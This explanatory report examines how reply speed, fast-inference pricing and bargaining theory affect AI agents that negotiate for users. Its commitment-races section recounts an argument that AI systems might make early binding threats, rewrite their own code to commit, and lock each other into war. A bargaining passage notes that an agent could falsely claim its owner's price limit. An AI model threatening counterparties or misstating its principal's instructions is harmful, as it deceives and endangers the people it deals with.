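# Speed advantages when AI agents negotiate for users

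## What does it mean for one negotiating agent to be faster than another?

A negotiating agent is software that searches, bargains and makes deals with authority from a person or firm, called its principal. Programs with fixed rules have bid in auctions and traded shares for decades. Newer agents run on large language models, which take instructions in ordinary language and write their own messages, so they can haggle over almost anything people can describe in words. Some answer faster than others. Whether the faster ones get better deals, and whether that would be fair, depends a lot on what "faster" means.

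### From instructions to a deal

A negotiating agent starts with its user's instructions: what to buy or sell, the worst acceptable price, a deadline, and perhaps some preferences about delivery or condition. These instructions are rarely complete. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economics chapter by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues on markets with AI agents, contrasts a home seller, who mostly wants a high price soon, with a home buyer, who may care about dozens of things, from commuting time to the age of the house. The agent has to infer whatever the buyer left out.

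The agent then looks for counterparties and makes an offer or answers one. Each time a message arrives, the agent's software passes it to the model along with the history of the talks. The model may call tools, such as a price search or a stock database, before it writes an acceptance, a refusal or a counteroffer. At some point the agent must also decide whether it may close the deal without asking its principal. Shahidi and colleagues consider when to act and when to defer to the principal one of the central design problems. This decision also affects speed because asking the principal takes time.

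Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI negotiators that reach binding terms with suppliers, at a volume no human team could handle, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). Consumers are not as far along. Personal agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots shop for their users, and Moore and Moore (2026), in *Welcome to the B2A Economy*, tested four such agents over 11,307 runs. (Moore and Moore work at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with an interest in the market's growth.) The agents chose among products and software but did not haggle. Two personal agents may soon haggle with each other, for instance over a used bicycle. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, reports that the AI developer Anthropic, before letting its own agents bargain in this way, is asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing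 the other side.

### The terms of a bargain

The bicycle's seller will not accept less than $200, and a student would pay up to $260. These are their reservation prices, the worst prices at which each would still make the deal. The $60 difference is the surplus, which the sale price divides between them. At $230 each side gains $30; at $250 the seller gains $50 and the student $10. Neither side normally knows the other's reservation price, so much of the bargaining is guessing it.

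Now a shop across town offers the student an identical bicycle for $240. That is his outside option, what he gets if the talks with the seller fail. It lowers his reservation price to $240 and the surplus to $40.

Speed can matter once a second buyer appears. Suppose both buyers' agents offer $230. If the marketplace applies time priority, meaning it serves equally good offers in order of arrival, the bicycle goes to the buyer whose offer reached the server first. The other buyer may have wanted it more and might have offered $240 given another minute.

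### Where the seconds go

Latency is the time from an agent's receipt of a message to the arrival of its reply. For a single call to a model, Microsoft gives a simple formula: the time to the first token, plus the time between tokens multiplied by the number of tokens. (A token is a fragment of text, about three-quarters of an English word on average.) An agent's reply involves more than one call to a model, so the full sum is longer:

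latency = network + queueing + time to first token + (tokens generated ÷ tokens per second) + tool calls + human approval

The network accounts for a small share of an agent's response time. In *Held While Waiting* (2026), a study of what agents occupy on cloud servers while they wait, the round trip between the client and the model took about 200 milliseconds. Queueing delay varies far more, so the same agent can respond faster at some times of day than at others. Under the standard queueing model in *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026), response time equals service time divided by one minus the share of capacity in use. A server therefore takes twice as long to respond when half busy as when idle, and ten times as long at 90% of capacity.

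The model has to process its input before it writes anything, so a long contract or a long history of offers adds seconds to its response time. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol takes 2.34 seconds to produce its first token with about 50,000 tokens of input, and 15.14 seconds with about 850,000. Published figures like these usually include network and queueing delays, so adding those delays again would count them twice.

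Agents spend most of their time generating text. *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) reports that generation took 60% to 98% of the total time across its agents when the servers were not saturated. Reasoning models account for much of this, because they write thousands of tokens of working before they start the answer. The number of tokens a model writes matters as much as how fast it writes them. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 used 78,000 for the same score.

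Each tool call adds to an agent's running time, and tool calls took between 2% and 29% of that time in *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026). OpenAI's *Latency optimization* advises developers to merge several steps into one request, which can save time without a faster model by avoiding extra round trips.

Human approval is the least predictable part of an agent's response time, since a user who is asleep can add eight hours. *TraceLab* (2026) examined 253,391 tool calls by OpenAI's coding agent Codex and measured the delay around each call beyond the tool's own running time. The median delay was 0.13 seconds, but in the slowest 1% of calls it was 10 seconds or more. The paper suggests that waits for approval, human or automatic, may explain many of those longer delays.

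For a rough comparison, suppose two agents each look up two facts and then send a reply of about 270 tokens, or 200 words. The slow agent runs on Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest reasoning effort, the setting for how much the model reasons before answering. Artificial Analysis' *Anthropic*, a page of measurements for that company's models, lists its time to the first token of the answer as 244.84 seconds. Its writing speed can be estimated at 60 tokens a second, since Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 55 to 69 for the preceding version. The fast agent runs on the small Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning, which starts to answer after 1.01 seconds. In *Held While Waiting*, a whole call to Haiku took a median of 4.23 seconds, with length limits centred on about 270 tokens, and a tool call took 0.97 seconds.

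| Part of one reply | Slow reasoning agent | Fast small agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two tool calls | 1.9 s | 1.9 s |
| Network, queueing, reading and reasoning | 244.8 s | 1.0 s |
| Writing the reply | 4.5 s | 3.2 s |
| Total | 251 s | 6 s |
| Total if the principal takes ten minutes to approve | 851 s | 606 s |

The fast agent is about forty times quicker, and nearly all of the gap comes from reasoning that the slow agent's owner chose to pay for. Over ten rounds, the slow agent would spend 42 minutes on its replies and the fast one about a minute. A shorter network connection would save either agent at most a fifth of a second. If a person has to approve each reply, the ratio drops to 1.4, so a race between agents presupposes that their owners let them reply without approval.

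The table also makes the trade-off between ability and speed look larger than it is. At low effort, Claude Fable 5.2 begins its answer after 7.12 seconds and scores 54 on Artificial Analysis' general index of ability. Claude Haiku 5.5, the newer small model, begins after 5.70 seconds at low effort, only 1.42 seconds sooner, and scores 19. The models differ more in cost, at $3.10 per test task for Fable 5.2 and about 4 cents for Haiku 5.5.

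### Four advantages under one name

People who call one agent "faster" than another may mean that it replies more quickly, reasons better, handles more negotiations in parallel, or has better access to data and tools.

When two offers are equal and the marketplace applies time priority, the agent that replies faster wins the bicycle. A faster agent would also win the deal if the buyer's agent had a first-proposal bias, a tendency to accept the first proposal it receives, even if no rule favoured early proposals.

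Better reasoning might get the same bicycle for $215, but it often takes longer. PYMNTS describes an MIT study of more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents in which the overall winner reasoned through its preparation before each of its nearly 400 negotiations. Raising the reasoning effort therefore improves an agent's reasoning at the expense of its speed, and a stronger model's win in an experiment is not evidence about speed unless the researchers held latency equal.

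Running negotiations in parallel can improve an agent's outside option. Shahidi and colleagues point out that an agent can seek and compare many quotes at once at far lower cost than a human go-between. If the student's agent talks to twenty sellers, it has a good chance of finding the $240 bicycle, and it can then confidently refuse $250. Each reply may take as long as before, but the whole job seems fast to the principal, which is probably why people confuse parallelism with low latency.

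Access to data and tools determines which deals an agent can find. Moore and Moore found that Muse almost always begins with Meta's own catalogue, from which it takes at most 50 options, and that it looks at three product pages on average when it also browses the web. An agent with a live feed of new listings would reach the seller earlier than Muse, even if both used the same model and had the same latency. Some of this access requires users to give up privacy. Bisaha (2026) reports in *AI agents can save you money* that users who want the most from a personal agent must give technology companies more of their private data.

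### What faster inference costs

Quicker replies are the easiest of the four to buy, because the labs list them on their pricing pages. The prices below, in dollars per million tokens of input and output, come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and, for Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *Pricing*.

| Model | Standard | Fast | Ultrafast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $16 / $80 | $24 / $120 until 28 February 2027, then $48 / $240 |
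| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $4 / $20 | $6 / $30 until 28 February 2027, then $12 / $60 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $16 / $80 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $8 / $40 | – |

Anthropic's customers can pay double to run the same model at up to 2.5 times the speed. Anthropic's *Fast mode* specifies that the gain is in tokens per second, with little change in the time to the first token. This still helps a negotiating agent that reasons before it replies, because the model generates its reasoning as tokens too. At the full 2.5 times, the slow agent's 245 seconds would fall to roughly 100.

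Ultrafast is faster still. When OpenAI introduced it in August, for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, it offered up to 750 tokens a second, as much as 14 times the standard speed. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) advertised the service as "turning speed into a competitive advantage" and named commerce among its uses. An agent can use the extra speed to reason more before it replies. In a minute, a model at 60 tokens a second can write 3,600 tokens of reasoning, and a model at 750 can write 45,000, so under a deadline the faster agent can also be more thorough. Developers can build on Ultrafast only through an organisation to which OpenAI has granted access, according to OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ*, so being able to pay is not enough.

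At 60 tokens a second, the slow agent generates about 15,000 tokens in its 250 seconds, which cost 60 cents at the standard rate for Claude Fable 5.2 and $1.20 in fast mode. Over ten rounds of negotiation, fast mode would add $6. That is a tenth of the surplus in the bicycle deal but negligible in a supply contract, so fast mode is much easier to justify for large deals than for small ones. It now costs twice the standard rate, down from six times when Anthropic launched it for Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. OpenAI also offers a discount for slower service, taking 40% off some models for customers who can wait up to eight hours.

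### Three meanings of fairness

If money buys speed and speed wins deals, someone will call the result unfair, and they could mean three different things by it.

One requirement is that equal offers get equal treatment, regardless of which arrives first. The bicycle's seller could meet it by collecting offers until the evening and then drawing lots between the two $230 offers. This rule keeps buyers from losing to an equal offer just because it arrived sooner, but it doesn't address the price.

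A balanced division of surplus concerns fairness between the two sides of the deal. A sale at $230 splits the $60 surplus evenly and a sale at $250 does not, regardless of who got there first. Anthropic's question to the law firms, about serving a client without crushing the other party, concerns this kind of fairness. An even split is hard to check because an outsider sees the price but has to guess the reservation prices.

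The third meaning is equal access to good agents. Shahidi and colleagues hope that AI could give every user the bargaining power of someone who trades often. This would help a person who buys a home once a decade negotiate with professionals who deal in homes daily, but only if the person can afford an agent comparable to the professional's and the provider will sell it to them. Even with equal access, people could still complain on the other two counts. Two buyers could rent the same ultrafast agent and one would still lose the bicycle by a few milliseconds, while the seller, with an identical agent, held both of them to $250.

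## When does bargaining theory favour the faster side?

Economists' standard model of how delay affects bargaining comes from Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982), in which two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie. In the bicycle example, the pie is the $60 surplus between the seller's reservation price of $200 and the student's of $260. The seller names a price. The student accepts, or refuses and names another price, and they can continue for as long as they want. Neither is bound by earlier offers, and each knows the other's reservation price.

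The players settle because a deal loses value as they wait. In the model, the discount factor, d, is the fraction of its value that a deal keeps when it comes one round later. If d is 0.9, a $10 gain in the next round is worth $9 now.

### The first proposer's edge

Call the proposer's share of the surplus x. If the student refuses the seller's offer, he becomes the proposer and can expect x, but one round later, so refusing is worth dx to him. The seller has no reason to offer him more than dx, and he has no reason to take less. That leaves the seller with 1 − dx. Since she is the proposer, her share is also x:

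x = 1 − dx, which gives x = 1/(1 + d)

With d at 0.9, the proposer gets 52.6% of the surplus. The bicycle sells for $231.58 if the seller makes the first offer and for $228.42 if the student does. They agree on the first offer, so nobody waits, and the price depends only on what a refusal would have lost them.

The seller might try a bluff and announce that she will never go below $250. If the student refuses anyway, she is better off settling for less than waiting forever, so he can ignore her. Rubinstein admits only plans in which every step would still be in the player's interest when the time came to take it, a condition that game theorists call subgame perfection. (Threats that an agent can make binding are another matter.)

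Only one division passes this test. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, a survey by Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), reproduces a short proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton. Let M be the largest share that a proposer gets in any equilibrium and m the smallest. A player who refuses an offer gets at most M a round later, which is worth dM now, so the proposer can always secure 1 − dM, and therefore m ≥ 1 − dM. A player who refuses also gets at least m a round later, so M ≤ 1 − dm. Together these inequalities give M − m ≤ d(M − m). Since d is below 1, M and m must be equal.

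The proposer's advantage shrinks as rounds get shorter. Suppose the deal loses 10% of its value per day. If each round takes a day, the side that makes the first offer gets $1.58 more than half of the $60. If each round takes an hour, it gets about 7 cents more, and if each takes a second, about two-thousandths of a cent more. With rounds that short, an agent gains practically nothing just from making the first offer.

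### Unequal reply times

So far, both sides have taken the same time over each round. Now suppose the seller's agent, A, takes t_A seconds to answer an offer with a counteroffer, and the student's agent, B, takes t_B seconds. The seller and the student discount the future at the same rate, r per second. A deal then keeps a fraction d_A = exp(−r t_A) of its value while A prepares a counteroffer, and d_B = exp(−r t_B) while B does.

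Write x for A's share when A proposes and y for B's share when B proposes. Each proposer again leaves the other side just what a refusal would be worth:

x = 1 − d_B y

y = 1 − d_A x

Putting the second equation into the first gives A's share as first proposer:

x = (1 − d_B)/(1 − d_A d_B)

When the delays are short, 1 − d_B is close to r t_B, and 1 − d_A d_B is close to r(t_A + t_B). The discount rate cancels, and A's share tends to

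t_B/(t_A + t_B)

If A replies in one second and B in nine, A takes 90% of the surplus and the bicycle sells for $254. If the student had the faster agent instead, the price would be $206. Dividing both delays by ten, or even by a thousand, changes neither price.

If the surplus shrinks while the agents argue, A can demand whatever would be lost while B prepares a counteroffer, because B loses that much by refusing. Likewise, B can demand whatever would be lost during A's turns. If they argued until nothing remained, nine-tenths of the surplus would be lost during B's turns, so A's share is nine-tenths.

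The two agents compared in the previous section took about 6 and 251 seconds per reply, so this formula would give the faster one 98% of the surplus. The slower agent's owner could win some of that back by paying for faster inference. But if both owners bought the same 2.5-fold speed-up, the ratio of their agents' reply times would stay the same, and so would their shares, despite the expense. On this theory, owners have a motive to enter an arms race even when it benefits neither of them.

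Patience can offset speed. Binmore and colleagues show that when two players reply equally fast but discount at different rates, r_A and r_B, A's share tends to r_B/(r_A + r_B). If their reply times, t_A and t_B, also differ, it tends to r_B t_B/(r_A t_A + r_B t_B). If a traveller looking for a room at midnight discounts at nine times the hotel's rate, the traveller's agent would have to reply nine times as fast as the hotel's just to split the surplus evenly.

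Binmore and colleagues acknowledge that a player who has refused an offer has no obvious reason to sit through a fixed delay before making another, but answer that this objection becomes less serious as the delay shrinks towards zero. *A Non-cooperative Bargaining Model with Strategically Timed Offers* (1993) addresses it more directly by letting players choose when to speak, with a minimum wait between a player's own offers. If both can react almost instantly, every equilibrium resembles Rubinstein's and the players waste nothing. If reacting takes time, they may settle late, and the possible delay grows with their reaction times. Faster agents could therefore benefit both principals by avoiding waste, whatever their effect on the division.

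### How much do a few seconds cost?

The 90% result is less alarming than it looks, because it requires the student's agent to give up $24 of its $30 to avoid a tiny loss. At an interest rate of 5% a year, a ten-second delay on $100 costs less than two ten-thousandths of a cent. For the agent to concede so much over so little, both agents must be exactly rational, each must know that the other is, and they must be able to divide money without limit.

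In *Alternating Bid Bargaining with a Smallest Money Unit*, van Damme, Selten and Winter (1989) showed what happens when the last of these assumptions fails. Suppose both agents expect a price of $250. In Rubinstein's model, the student's agent can offer a tiny fraction of a cent less, and the seller's agent will accept because the seller would lose more by waiting. Repeating this argument rules out every price except Rubinstein's. But if prices come in whole cents, the smallest reduction is one cent. The seller loses far less than that by waiting a few seconds, so her agent refuses and holds out for $250. Neither agent can gain by departing from $250, or from $210 or any other price in the range, if both agents expect it.

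Van Damme and colleagues calculated how large a sum has to be before this simple argument stops working, assuming the smallest unit of money is one cent and the interest rate is 10% a year.

| Time between offers | Sum up to which any division is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 1 day | $36.50 |
| 1 hour | $876 |
| 1 minute | $52,576 |
| 1 second | $3,225,806 |

For the $60 bicycle surplus at 5% a year, the argument fails only if each round lasts more than 29 hours. Between agents that reply in seconds, the 90% split is one of 6,001 possible divisions in whole cents. Agreement can also be delayed. Van Damme and colleagues constructed equilibria in which the players reach almost any agreement in almost any round, because each expects to get nothing if it deviates from the plan.

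Their result depends on whether money or the cost of waiting is measured more finely. If the money unit shrinks while the delay stays fixed, Rubinstein's division returns. Binmore and colleagues judged that bargainers usually distinguish amounts of money more finely than discount factors. That is plausible for people but less so for software, which can compute a discount factor to fifteen decimal places on a marketplace that accepts only whole cents. For most consumer deals, the better conclusion is that interest over a few seconds gives neither side an advantage, and that something else has to settle the price.

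One possible cost of delay is the bill for computing. The slow agent in the previous section used about 60 cents' worth of tokens per reply, roughly 25,000 times the interest on $60 over the same 250 seconds. Rubinstein also solved a version in which each player pays a fixed sum per round instead of losing a percentage. The first proposer takes the whole surplus if its cost is lower, but gets only an amount equal to the other side's cost for one round if its cost is higher. This would favour the cheaper agent, whichever replied sooner. The prediction is hard to believe as it stands, because a cent's difference in costs can change a player's share from everything to almost nothing, but an owner who pays little per reply can afford to haggle for longer.

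People in laboratories do not follow the model closely either. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* gave players unequal discount factors and found that learning and fairness shaped the outcome along with rationality. The paper could explain the size of the deviations only by assuming a bias towards refusing inequitable offers. Players with such a bias would reject offers like a 90–10 split.

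Language models respond strongly to patience when their instructions mention it. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between agents built on nine models, and told the agents the discount factors, which measure patience. These factors accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that the design could explain, and capability, the buyer's type and who proposed first accounted for the rest. Yet the agents took 2.98 rounds on average, against 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark, so they were not simply working out the equilibrium and agreeing on it.

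The discount factor in an agent's instructions also need not match how much delay harms its principal. Liang and Xu point out that the principal can choose this factor freely, and that the best choice varies with the role and the model. A principal with a slow agent could therefore instruct it to bargain as if delay did no harm. It is doubtful that this would work outside an experiment, because Liang and Xu's agents took each other's patience as given, whereas a real opponent has no reason to believe a claim to be patient.

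Private information further weakens the link between speed and price. In one model from Binmore and colleagues' survey, a player does not know whether the other has a high or a low cost of delay. In some equilibria, a high-cost player accepts the opening demand, while a low-cost player refuses it and gets better terms with a counteroffer. Accepting promptly therefore reveals a weak bargaining position. But the model has many other equilibria, and Binmore and colleagues thought theorists had no firm basis for choosing among them.

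### When waiting really is expensive

Speed matters again when delay reduces the deal's value through something other than interest. Suppose two agents are haggling over a spare concert ticket after the band has started playing, and the $60 surplus falls steadily to zero over an hour. A nine-second reply now costs 15 cents and a one-second reply nearly 2 cents. Both exceed the smallest money unit, so the objection about whole cents is much weaker, and the faster side can again expect about $54. Fresh fish, advertising space and electricity can also become worthless while the parties talk.

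The parties may also fear that the talks will collapse. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, compared this fear with impatience as a motive to agree and found that each leads to a single equilibrium. If every refused offer has a probability p of being the last, 1 − p takes the place of the discount factor. Speed gives no advantage when the danger is that a refusal will offend the other side into leaving, because fast and slow agents face the same risk. It does help when an outside event might end the talks at any moment, because a slow reply leaves more time for that to happen. For example, if a dispatcher has a 10% chance each minute of sending off a half-empty truck and $60 is at stake, a nine-second reply risks 90 cents and a one-second reply risks 10 cents, so the split is again 90–10.

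Outside options limit what a slow agent can lose. In the alternating-offers model, an outside option has no effect unless it beats what the player would get by continuing to bargain. Buying the shop's bicycle for $240 would leave the student $20 better off. If both agents are equally fast, he gains $30 by bargaining with the seller, so the shop makes no difference. If the seller's agent is nine times faster, he would gain only $6 by bargaining, so he can credibly threaten to leave, and the seller has to lower the price from $254 to $240.

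That protection lasts only until the shop's offer expires. If that happens while the student's agent is composing a reply, the price can return to $254, so a delay of a few seconds can cost him $14.

The result depends on the order of moves. It holds if a player can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer from the other side. Binmore and colleagues report that Shaked found several equilibria when a player can instead leave after the other side refuses their offer, as in fast telephone markets. The threat that an offer is final works in only some of these equilibria.

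### Deadlines and last offers

A fixed end to the talks can matter more than any discount rate. Suppose the marketplace allows ten offers and the student makes the tenth. The seller must take it or get nothing, so she can offer him one cent of the surplus and keep $59.99. When the seller makes the ninth offer, she refuses anything less than $59.99, because a short wait costs her less than a cent. He can get no more than a cent in that round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier offer. The bicycle sells for about $200.01, or for $259.99 if the seller makes the last offer. As van Damme and colleagues observe, the final proposer takes nearly everything when rounds are short and money has a smallest unit. If money were infinitely divisible, the small losses from waiting would add up over a long enough series of rounds and bring the price back to Rubinstein's.

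Deadlines usually fix a time rather than a number of offers, so latency can decide which agent makes the last offer. Suppose one agent needs one second to compose a counteroffer and the other needs nine, but both can accept instantly through a standing instruction. If the faster agent makes an offer with eight seconds left, the slower one has no time to counter. But if the marketplace lets either side make an offer at any time, the slower agent can prepare one in advance and release it half a second before the deadline, when the faster agent can only accept or refuse.

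Economists have also tried to explain why so many people settle only at the last minute. In a study of deadline bargaining, Gneezy and colleagues (2003) describe a model by Fershtman and Seidmann in which a player who refuses an offer is committed to never accepting a worse one. Negotiators in that model wait until the deadline, no matter how quickly they could have agreed.

*What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025) adds the case of a bargainer who does not know what time it is. Such a bargainer may rationally refuse an ultimatum, since a better offer might still come. The other side then has to concede something near the deadline to keep the talks alive, so not knowing the time gives the bargainer power. The model allows only two possible agreements and no side payments, so it fits haggling over a price poorly. It may still be relevant to AI agents, because a language model has no clock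 of its own and an agent can plan around a deadline only if its software supplies the time.

### Two parties alone, or many after one deal

All of these results concern one buyer and one seller negotiating only with each other. A second buyer might also want the bicycle and be willing to pay up to $250, while the student would still pay up to $260. Binmore and colleagues compare several sets of rules for this situation, and the choice of rules can change the price by $20 even when the buyers and their reply speeds stay the same. Under the first set, the seller announces a price to both buyers, and if they refuse it, both make counteroffers at the same time. The student gets the bicycle for about $250, since the seller could sell it to the rival for nearly that much. Under the second, the seller telephones one buyer at a time and can switch only when it is her turn to make an offer. The price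 is then about $230, the same as without the rival, because a separate negotiation with the rival would bring her only half of a smaller surplus.

In larger markets, the advantage comes from finding partners quickly rather than replying quickly. Binmore and colleagues describe a model by Rubinstein and Wolinsky in which buyers and sellers keep meeting new partners while they bargain. As the rounds shorten, the sellers' share approaches a/(a + b), where a is a seller's chance of meeting a buyer in each round and b is a buyer's chance of meeting a seller. If sellers meet new buyers nine times as often as buyers meet new sellers, they get 90% of the surplus. The arithmetic is the same as for reply times, but here an agent would gain by searching in parallel, not by answering its current partner faster.

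Competition between buyers can also make a race pointless. Rubinstein and Wolinsky considered one seller who is randomly matched with one of two identical buyers in each round. She sells to the first buyer she meets, at a price close to the most that either would pay, so that buyer gets the item but hardly any surplus. Being first benefits a buyer only if the price leaves some surplus, as happens with a posted price or an offer that nobody has time to raise.

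When the price does leave the buyer a gain, a very small difference in latency can matter. If two agents that reply in 1.000 and 1.001 seconds work for rival buyers who both offer $230 under time priority, the faster agent's buyer gets the bicycle, and the student could lose his whole $30 gain. If the same two agents haggled with each other instead, the reply-time formula would put them within three cents of an even split.

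## Can an agent gain by committing first or by reacting fastest?

In Rubinstein's model, the student can ignore a seller who swears never to go below $250. The threat works if she can bind herself to it. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) gives the example of a house worth $20,000 to its buyer. The buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and lets the seller see it. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, so he can honestly refuse to pay it. A seller who prefers $16,000 to no sale then gives in.

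### The first binding demand

Suppose two agents, A and B, have $100 to divide. Each names a demand. If the demands add up to $100 or less, each gets what it asked for; otherwise both get nothing. When they choose at the same moment, any pair of demands that adds up to exactly $100 is an equilibrium, so the rules don't favour 50–50 over 90–10. But if A can first announce a demand of $90 that it cannot retract, B has to choose between $10 and nothing. If B commits first, B gets the $90. Committing first rather than second is therefore worth $80 to either agent, and a lead of a millisecond is enough, provided the other agent sees the commitment before making its own.

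Schelling imagined a society in which saying "cross my heart" makes any offer final. If both parties there know each other's reservation prices, whoever makes the first firm offer wins and the bargaining is over.

Real commitments are harder to make. Schelling discussed bargaining through an agent with fixed instructions, such as a buyer's representative whose board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. A software agent whose owner is asleep is in a similar position. The eight-hour wait for approval could help it here, though it would be a handicap in a race to reply. But the seller must be able to check the limit, and an agent can write "my owner won't let me go above $210" whether or not it is true. The limit would be more convincing if the marketplace stored it and blocked higher bids. Even then, the seller might telephone the owner, much as Schelling's seller could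 pay the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet.

### When commitments collide

Schelling also considered bargaining by letter, where a commitment binds its author once signed, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. If both parties sign before either letter arrives, there is no sale. He pointed out that a party known to be unreachable has an advantage, because no message can deter it from committing.

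Electronic messages arrive in a fraction of a second, but an agent may not read them that quickly. If its software checks for messages only between replies, an agent that reasons for four minutes won't see a new message until it finishes. If a fast opponent commits during that time, the slow agent may also commit without having seen the opponent's commitment.

The risk that both agents commit and get nothing grows with the size of their demands. Suppose A and B must each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to commit to $90 or wait. If only one commits, it gets $90 and the other gets $10. If both wait, they get $50 each, and if both commit, they get nothing. When nothing distinguishes the two agents, in equilibrium each commits with a probability of 80%, and committing and waiting both yield $18 on average. Both commit 64% of the time. If the demand is $60 instead, each commits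 only 20% of the time, both commit 4% of the time, and each gets $48 on average. A known difference in speed can also prevent both from committing, because B takes the $10 if it is sure that A has already committed.

Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, showed that rational players may deadlock even when they can back down. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, analysed a simple version of this model. The players make their demands, and each then learns privately whether they would lose nothing by backing down or more than the whole pie. If each player faces the large loss with probability q, there is always an equilibrium in which they deadlock with probability q², or 9% when q is 30%. When q is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of deadlock.

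If both agents plan to ask for $50, each has an incentive to ask for more. If A asks for $90 and then finds that it can retreat for free, it can still accept $50. If A cannot retreat, there is a 70% chance that B can, in which case A gets $90. A 70% chance of $90 is worth $63, more than the $50 A would have got by asking for half.

Demanding too much can backfire when a larger retreat costs more, as in Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (2023). Suppose A and B are splitting $100, B has asked for $50, each dollar of retreat costs 50 cents in lost reputation, and there is no second round. If A demands $90, B would have to retreat by $40 to get $10, at a cost of $20, so B prefers no deal. A is then better off retreating to $50, also at a cost of $20, leaving A with $30. If A had demanded $60, B could have retreated to $40 at a cost of only $5. Dutta also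 found that familiar bargainers, modelled as players who would renegotiate any plan that left both worse off than necessary, agree at once. Collisions should therefore be more common between strangers than between regular trading partners.

### Committing before thinking

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argued that advanced AI systems could fall into commitment races with far more at stake than the price of a house. He considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. They make threats whenever threats will work and give in whenever resisting would leave them worse off, so the one that commits first can dictate to the other. Software may also be able to commit more firmly than people can, by altering its own code.

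Whether an agent gains by committing first depends on how much it has learned about the other when it commits, not on which agent commits earlier by the clock. If B works out that A is going to insist on $90, B will settle for $10 even if A has not spoken yet. If B commits before thinking about A at all, nothing it later learns can make it yield. Fast reasoning could therefore be a disadvantage, since the quicker thinker may be the first to discover that the other won't yield.

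If committing first brings an advantage, agents have a reason to commit while they know very little. Kokotajlo imagined two AI systems that each resolve, early on, to punish bullies. One treats any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a different formula for a fair division. When they meet years later, each sees the other as a bully, and their commitments lock them into war. Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents could end up in this position, because they would all benefit from thinking for longer, but each can gain by committing a little sooner than the rest.

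He was not sure this would be a big problem. It is a smaller one for a shopping agent, because after a collision over a bicycle, the buyer and seller usually just look elsewhere.

### Ways out of the race

An agent can remove the motive for racing by refusing to reward unfair demands. Suppose A and B are dividing $100 and B considers an even split fair. If A demands $90, B can accept with a probability just below 50/90, or about 55%. A then gets slightly less than $50 on average, so it would have done better to ask for half. If A demands $60, B would accept just under five times in six, so an honest disagreement of that size about what is fair would prevent only about one deal in six. This policy deters A only if A knows about it before committing. Otherwise, B's refusals hurt them both without changing A's demand.

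B could instead make a conditional commitment, such as "if you have already bound yourself to $90, I take $10; otherwise I demand $90". This avoids a clash, but whoever commits first still gets the larger share. A promise to take half if the other side does the same could remove that advantage too. Both rules require each agent to read and verify the other's commitment, and B's rule also requires a shared record of which commitment came first. A compulsory waiting period before commitments become binding would give agents time to notice a clash and withdraw, but only if they couldn't make binding commitments elsewhere.

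*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) (ASI is artificial superintelligence) also proposes that an agent should not simulate its opponent until it has committed, so that the opponent's stubbornness cannot influence its commitment. This assumes that agents can control what they learn about each other, and that both will choose reasonable demands without simulating each other first. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and now claimed only that the method could stop a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster.

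Two agents haggling on a marketplace normally see each other's messages but not each other's code or instructions, so conditional commitments that the marketplace records and enforces look more practical than methods that depend on predicting how the other side thinks.

### Sellers that reprice faster than their rivals

When sellers compete on price, it can be better to move last. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, studied markets where one seller can change its prices more often than another. The slower seller knows that its rival will soon respond to any price it sets. A price cut will win few customers, because the rival will cut too, and a price rise will lose few, because the rival will follow it part of the way up. The slower seller therefore charges more than it would if both set prices at the same time. The faster seller also charges more than it would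 in that case, but still undercuts the slower one.

In the model, the slower seller maximises a weighted average:

(1 − w) × profit while the rival's price stays put + w × profit after the rival has responded

If customers arrive evenly and the faster seller sets n prices for every one of its rival's, w = (n − 1)/n.

For example, suppose two shops buy a medicine for $10 a bottle. At equal prices each sells 100 bottles a week, and every dollar of difference moves ten customers to the cheaper shop. One shop always reprices weekly. The other's prices and both shops' weekly profits depend on how often it reprices:

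| Faster shop reprices | Weekly shop's price | Faster shop's price | Weekly shop's profit | Faster shop's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly (no faster) | $20.00 | $20.00 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Daily | $24.00 | $22.00 | $1,120 | $1,440 |
| Hourly | $24.96 | $22.48 | $1,125 | $1,557 |
| Instantly | $25.00 | $22.50 | $1,125 | $1,563 |

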